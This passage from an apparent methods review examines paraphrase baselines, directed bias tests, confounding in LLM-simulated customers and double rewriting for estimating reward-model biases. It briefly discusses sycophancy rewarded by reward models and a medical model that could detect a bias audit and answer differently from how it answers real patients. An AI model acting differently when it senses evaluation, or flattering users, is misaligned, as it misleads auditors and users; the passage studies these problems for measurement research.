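The simpler check mentioned in the first section compares the edit with repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt. By that check, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise would explain in 14 of the 24 comparisons. Two of these involved the gender swap in the 70-billion-parameter model. But 12 of those 14 effects, including both gender-swap effects, were not found when the edit was compared with a paraphrase instead. Yang and colleagues warn that the two checks also differ in their statistics. The sampling check compares ten sampled answers per prompt. The paraphrase check uses either the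 model's probabilities or the majority of three answers, depending on the measure, and is stricter because the edit must have a larger effect than the paraphrase. These differences may explain why some of the 12 effects disappeared.

The rerun weakens the claim that gender itself affects these decisions. It weakens the comparison with humans less, because a model that changes its triage advice when a sentence is reworded may still be less consistent than a clinician. Researchers would have to show clinicians the paraphrases too to find out.

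### Whether the test can miss a real effect

Yang and colleagues included two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, 84 and 96 percentage points more than the paraphrase changed. For the negative control, they asked the same question after adding a year to the patient's age. This had almost no effect, although one of the five measures just reached significance in the smaller model (p = 0.046).

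These controls show that the method detects a very large effect and rarely reports an effect where none should exist. They give little evidence about whether it can detect an effect of a few points, which is the size one would expect of gender bias in triage. With 100 cases, such effects are hard to detect from changed answers. If 15 cases change under exactly one of the two edits, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, and the rate of changed answers would have to be about 10 points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase to pass the corrected threshold. The divergences are more sensitive. In simulations, they often detected moderate effects that counts of changed answers missed.

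But the simulations assume that the edit and the paraphrase cause the same amount of incidental disturbance, and that any effect of gender is added to it. This may not be true of real edits. Replacing "he" with "she" leaves a sentence just as natural, whereas a synonym may sound odd or shift the emphasis. If the swap causes less incidental disturbance than the paraphrase, a real effect of gender can go undetected because the swap's total effect may be no larger than the paraphrase's.

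Paraphrases can also change the meaning. In a published example, a patient reports a "somewhat intense" ache after sneezing, and the paraphrase matched to the gender swap changes this to "fairly intense". This change could reasonably affect whether the patient is judged to need a doctor. The paraphrase matched to the expressive version of the same message ends by asking whether to "consider this urgent", which the patient never asked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes inflate the baseline and make the test too strict.

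For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched the size of the edit within the tolerance. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% did, and the rest all changed too little. Smaller paraphrases make it easier for an edit's effect to exceed the baseline, so the mismatch can't explain the null results for hesitant language, but it slightly weakens the positive result for expressive language.

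For these reasons, an edit may still have an effect even if the results don't show a larger effect than the paraphrase's. Ruling out a sizeable effect would require an equivalence test, like the one in the audit of SycEval.

### Equal amounts of change in different directions

A test that ignores the direction in which a model's decisions change can miss a bias, even with a large sample. Suppose a model decides whether each of 100 male patients needs a scan, then decides again after one of two edits.

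| Edit | "Yes" becomes "no" | "No" becomes "yes" | Answers changed | Net change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient becomes female | 14 | 0 | 14% | −14 points |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 |

Both edits change 14% of the answers, as in the MedQA result. But whenever the gender swap changes an answer, the patient loses a scan, while the paraphrase has no average effect. The percentage of changed answers doesn't capture this difference, and neither does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because both measure the size of a shift but not its direction.

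A directed test keeps the sign. Yang and colleagues used one on short professional biographies of professors and nurses, where they expected a bias. They asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession and recorded $y$, the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". Let $d_i$ be +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. The regression is

$$y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{para}} = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

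Half of the swaps go each way, so an incidental effect that pushes every edited biography towards "professor" largely cancels out. Across 4,472 biographies, $\beta$ was about −0.5 in both models, which chance could not plausibly explain. But the swap changed fewer than 1% more answers than the paraphrase did. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed an answer. If a model were undecided about a biography, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

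This matters for another of the paper's null results, on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. In 70 of its scenarios, changing the person from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but all of these tests were undirected. Yang and colleagues say their regression fits this benchmark less directly because each comparison is between one group and a single reference profile. A researcher could still run a simpler directed test by subtracting the paraphrase's signed shift in log-odds from the demographic edit's shift in each scenario, then testing whether the average difference is zero. Without such a test, the null result is weak evidence that the model treats the groups alike.

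### What the model infers from an edit

The fixed sentence in the MedPerturb rerun was "A family member came with me to the appointment." It has no medical content, but it implies that the patient is already seeing a doctor, and one of the questions was whether the patient should see one. An edit can change what a model infers about matters the prompt does not mention.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied this problem in simulated shopping. GPT-4o-mini played a customer who saw one of 40 grocery products at one of 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. When asked to fill in details that the prompt left out, the model gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival product and a later expiry date as the stated price rose. These details often vary together in real shops, but an experiment on price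 has to hold them fixed. The simulated customers' purchases rose with price at first and fell only later, whereas purchases in a survey of about 1,000 people fell as the price rose.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give a formula for the problem. Let $x$ stand for everything the prompt leaves open, and $a$ for the edited feature. The simulation produces

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x \mid a),$$

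while a randomised experiment would have $P(x)$ in place of $P(x \mid a)$, because the price a researcher assigns can't change who the customer is or which shop they are in. In the invented example below, the model guesses the type of shop from the price.

| Price | Would buy in a discount shop | Would buy in an upmarket shop | Chance that the model infers an upmarket shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
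| $4 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| $8 | 30% | 60% | 80% | 54% |

The higher price reduces purchases by 20 percentage points in either shop, but purchases fall by only 2 points in the simulation because the higher price also suggests richer customers.

A paraphrase baseline can't correct this, because a paraphrase of the $4 prompt keeps the $4 price, and the model infers the same mix of shops. The baseline therefore measures sensitivity to wording but not the effect of changing the inferred shop. If the price edit has a larger effect than paraphrasing, the researcher learns that the price matters in some way, but not how much of the effect comes from the price itself and how much from the inferred shop. If it doesn't, the researcher may wrongly conclude that customers ignore prices.

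Swapping a patient's gender can also change what the other details imply. Suppose a question describes a 28-year-old woman with an ache who is 5 feet 3 inches tall. Changing only the gender makes the patient an unusually short man, and the model may respond to his height. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gives a related example, in which a stated age of 65 may bring in assumptions about retirement, health or income.

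If researchers want to know how the model responds to the edited text, such an inference is a mediator and belongs in the measured effect. It is a problem if they attribute the response to gender or price alone. Editing one feature can remove its correlation with others in the text, but the model learned that correlation in training and can still infer the other features from the edited one. The effect of a direct edit may therefore include some of the influence of those inferred features, which the isolated effect should exclude.

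### Stating the missing details or the design

One remedy is to state the missing details in every version of the prompt. Gui and Toubia found that this helps up to a point. With 14 demographic facts about each customer, the predicted purchase rates missed the real ones by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a measure of how readily the customer spends money reduced the error to 9.7 points, but adding ten more variables raised it to 20.3. Gui and Toubia suspect that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they fixed a rival's price at $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola at that price or less and refused it at any higher price, which real shoppers would not do so consistently. However, they added the variables in only one order, so the choice of variables may matter as much as their number.

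Stating that a detail is neutral is even less reliable. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed simulated users' appetite for risk and found that their choice of phone-case colour changed too. They tested this pair of traits and a similar pair in 477 simulated settings with five models. The unrelated choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of settings when the prompt stated a preference about it, but in 38% to 76%, depending on the model, when the prompt said that the user had no preference. However, stating a definite preference sometimes weakened the response to the trait under study.

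To find out which details need attention, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about traits that the treatment cannot affect, such as race. These negative controls work like the placebo outcomes in the job-training data. If the answers differ between conditions by more than they vary across repeated runs, the edit has changed who the model is simulating. In their tests, adding details relevant to both the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias, while less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes increased it. For a gender swap, a researcher could similarly ask the model to guess the patient's income or medical history under each version, then state the details that differed, with the same values, in both versions.

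Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment, which they call unblinding. They argue that a prompt with a price in it is ambiguous, because a researcher may have set the price or the customer may have come across it. The two cases require different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. That is true, but a model may still make the wrong inference from a clear prompt.

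Their unblinded prompt, which explained that the price was random and gave its range, reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 53 to 40 points, which is still very large. After training on the survey data, its error was 13.4 points with blinded prompts throughout and 11.3 with unblinded ones.

The unblinded prompt is itself a compound treatment, because it mentions randomisation and also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour. Some or all of the improvement may come from the change of role, and testing an expert prompt that does not mention randomisation would show how much. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that an explicit experimental framing can alter the psychological process the simulation is supposed to reproduce.

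Unblinding a model, by telling it what was randomised, is better suited to forecasting human behaviour than to studying the model's own behaviour. If researchers tell a medical model that they chose the patient's gender at random, it could easily detect an audit for bias, and its answers might then differ from those it gives to real patients.

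## Rewriting text twice to isolate one attribute

A paraphrase baseline measures how much a harmless rewording changes a model's output. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) instead rewrite each text twice to try to cancel the unwanted changes. They designed the method for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

### What a reward model scores

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer in each pair is marked as preferred. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual training objective. If $r(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, training minimises

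$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula behind the Arena rankings, applied to single answers instead of whole models. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, so a reward model that gives flattery higher scores can produce a sycophantic chatbot.

A reward model takes the answer as part of its input and returns a single score, which does not show which features of the answer produced it. Attributing the score to length or tone therefore raises the same problem as attributing a refusal to a prompt's format. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in training data. As in Arena, longer answers may also contain more substance, so their higher scores may not reflect a preference for length.

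### Naive, single and double rewriting

The naive method compares the average scores of texts with and without an attribute. Regression can adjust for confounders the researcher has measured, as it does for length in Arena. With rewriting, the researcher doesn't have to list the confounders, because the texts being compared come from the same original. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one attribute, such as sentiment or length, and "change *nothing* else".

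GPT-4o does not fully comply when told to change only one attribute of a text. For example, it nearly always corrects typos too. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models changed the meaning of student essays even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. The grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edits also moved the essays in a common direction, whichever model made them.

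Double rewriting takes advantage of this regularity by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts have been through the rewriter. Let $W_i$ be 1 if text $y_i$ has the attribute and 0 if it does not, let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$, and let $R$ be the score. The estimates are

$$\hat\tau_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1}\Big[R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big],$$

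$$\hat\tau_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0}\Big[R\big(\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\tau_1$ is the average effect on the $n_1$ texts that have the attribute, and $\hat\tau_0$ is the average effect on the $n_0$ texts that lack it. The average effect over all texts weights $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_0$ by each group's share of the collection. A developer would use $\hat\tau_1$ to estimate how much score a model would lose by dropping its flattery, and $\hat\tau_0$ to estimate how much it could gain by adding flattery. Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially.

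Suppose the attribute adds 2 points to a text's score, and any rewriting adds 1 point because it tidies the text. One text would score 7 with the attribute and 5 without it.

| Original text | Score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 7 | 6 (removed) | 8 (restored) | 7 − 6 = 1 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Lacks the attribute | 5 | 8 (added) | 6 (removed) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

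Single rewriting gives an estimate of 1 or 3, depending on the direction of the rewrite, while double rewriting gives the true value in both directions. Double rewriting works here because the first rewrite corrects all the typos, so the second adds no further point. If every rewrite added another point, the second rewrites would score 9 and 7, and double rewriting would give estimates of 3 and 1.

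In one published example, a short and sloppily typed answer about video games scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version again, it scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length would be 0.038 points with a single rewrite but is only 0.007 with double rewriting, so most of the gain probably came from tidier prose.

### Errors that depend on direction

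Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the unwanted changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it. To see what happens otherwise, let $e_1$ be the average change in score from side effects when the rewriter adds the attribute, and $e_0$ the same when it removes it. If the true effect is $\tau$, the estimates are on average:

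| | Single rewriting | Double rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that have the attribute | $\tau - e_0$ | $\tau + e_1 - e_0$ |
| Texts that lack it | $\tau + e_1$ | $\tau + e_1 - e_0$ |

Double rewriting recovers the true effect exactly when the two rewriting errors are equal ($e_1 = e_0$), but it can do worse than single rewriting when they have opposite signs. For example, if the true effect is $\tau = 2$ and the errors are $e_1 = 1$ and $e_0 = -1$, single rewriting gives an estimate of 3 in either direction, while double rewriting gives 4.

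Rewriting answers to change their sycophancy could easily produce such errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied double rewriting to answers to opinionated questions. They told GPT-4o to add sycophancy by making an answer more agreeable, for instance by validating the user's perspective, and to remove it by taking out language that did this. The first instruction is likely to lengthen an answer and the second to shorten it. Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, but a preference for longer answers could explain part of that gap.

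Rewriting prompts to look more or less like tests has similar problems. When Devbunova used DeepSeek to rewrite ordinary queries in benchmark style, it sometimes filled in the answer, an error it could hardly make when rewriting benchmark questions as ordinary queries. Xiong and colleagues rewrote prompts only from test-like to realistic, which turned role-play into requests for advice. Rewriting those requests to be more test-like might not restore the role-play.

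*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote patients' own accounts in a clinical style, 34% of the rewrites in one group stated a numerical age that the patient had not given. An invented age would be less likely in a rewrite from clinical to everyday language.

He and colleagues guard against rewriting errors differently. They train a model to explain why one answer outscored another, and they count an explanation as supported only if adding the behaviour raises the lower score and removing it reduces the higher one. For one reward model, 65% of an explainer's proposals passed the first test but only 48% passed both. If rewriting itself adds a point to any score, a behaviour with no effect fails the removal test, but so does a behaviour worth half a point, because removing it still raises the score by half a point. Requiring both results therefore screens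 out errors that shift both scores in the same direction, though it can also reject real effects. It doesn't screen out errors when the rewriting itself improves the text while adding a behaviour and damages the text while removing one.

### Errors that interact with the attribute

The other assumption is that the unwanted changes add to the score without altering the effect of the attribute. If $Z$ stands for whatever the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ for whatever it may change, the score must have the form

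$$R = g(W, Z) + h(\xi).$$

Suppose flattery adds 3 points to a polished answer but only 1 to a rough one, where it sounds insincere. Double rewriting compares two polished answers, so it estimates the effect at 3 points even if every answer in the collection is rough. It could instead underestimate the effect of test-like formatting. If tidy prose is already enough to make a model behave as if it is being tested, adding a benchmark layout to tidied text may change its behaviour little, although the same layout would change it a lot in a carelessly typed message.

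The rewriter must also be able to restore the attribute it removed. In one published example, a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety scored 0.164, and GPT-4o's unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking", scored 0.047. When GPT-4o was told to make that version helpful again, it produced a request for more details about the pills, which scored 0.040. Comparing the two rewrites therefore suggests that helpfulness has a slightly negative effect, while comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a more plausible effect of 0.117. Reber and colleagues advise researchers to read samples of the rewrites and revise the instructions, which should catch obvious failures like this one.

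### Tests with known effects

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not affect a film review's score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. In one case, the original scored −7.6, and both rewrites, now free of typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Over the whole collection, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as more typos were added, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

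In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose score should not depend on length. They sampled over 9,000 film reviews so that length and sentiment became increasingly correlated. The naive estimate rose with this correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved. In the most extreme sample, every positive review was long and every negative one short. With no overlap, no adjustment could separate length from sentiment, but a rewriter can produce the missing short positive reviews.

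These tests are convincing for errors that GPT-4o makes in either direction, such as correcting typos. They provide little evidence about sycophancy, because the rewriter has no reason to treat adding an initial vowel differently from removing one.

### Length bias reconsidered

Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than the naive comparison suggested. They conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. One of the models was designed to correct several biases in another, including length bias. Double rewriting showed less improvement than the naive comparison did, and suggested that the correction might have made the model penalise complexity.

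Bharadwaj and colleagues later used double rewriting too, with less reassuring results. Four other reward models scored the longer version of an answer higher 60.1% of the time on average. That is not far from the 50% expected if length had no effect, but people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. Both studies can be right, because a reward model may respond only weakly to length and still not penalise padding as people do.

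In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found significant length-related biases in all five reward models they tested on mathematics problems. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues produced the long answers with a single rewrite, so their results include the effects of any other changes the rewriter made. But the same language model had written the concise answers, which should limit differences in style.

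### Politeness and the length of replies

The method also works for prompts if $R$ is a property of the model's reply, such as its length or whether it is a refusal. The politeness study from the first section, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, compares the length of replies to each prompt with the length of replies to a single rewrite of that prompt in the opposite tone. Reply length determines much of what companies pay to use a model. The study's prompts came from WildChat rather than from companies.

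The researchers drew 20,000 opening messages in English and kept the 15,961 pairs whose two versions differed in length by at most five tokens. Replies to polite prompts averaged 483.4 tokens and replies to the others averaged 495.7, a difference of 12.4 tokens before rounding, or 2.5%.

The reported effect is slightly larger, at 14.4 tokens with a standard error of 3.3, because the researchers also adjusted for prompt length. Politeness adds about two tokens to a prompt, and their regression associates each extra token with about one more token in the reply. The adjustment removes this part of the effect of politeness, so the unadjusted 12.4 is the better figure for a company forecasting its costs.

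Only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite. The polite versions are therefore mostly rewrites, while the others are mostly originals. If any rewriting shortened the reply by $s$ tokens, whatever its direction, it would create a gap of

$$0.792s - 0.208s = 0.584s.$$

If rewriting alone shortened replies by 21 tokens, about 4% of a typical reply, it would account for the whole estimate of 12.4 even if politeness had no effect. Rewriting might shorten replies by correcting grammar or clarifying a request. If it lengthened them instead, the study would understate the effect of politeness.

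The researchers checked 100 of the pairs they had excluded and found that grammar corrections were the main reason for the large differences in length. They conclude that the remaining pairs differ only in politeness. But many corrections change a prompt by just a token or two and would pass the five-token limit. The average semantic similarity of 0.93 between the two versions doesn't rule out such corrections either, since fixing a typo barely changes the meaning.

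The existing data could show how much this matters. If rewriting a prompt shortens the reply by $s$ tokens, whether the rewrite adds or removes politeness, the apparent reduction is too large by $s$ for prompts that were originally impolite or neutral, and too small by $s$ for those that were originally polite. The researchers could report the two groups separately and average them with equal weight to cancel the error. Double rewriting would cancel it within each group, so it would also show whether politeness matters more for one group than the other. It would cost little, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

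Neither remedy would remove changes that always accompany politeness. In a published example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" becomes "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" The rewrite adds courtesy and turns a command into a question, and reversing it undoes both changes. A third version, "Please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format", would separate them by adding courtesy while keeping the command.
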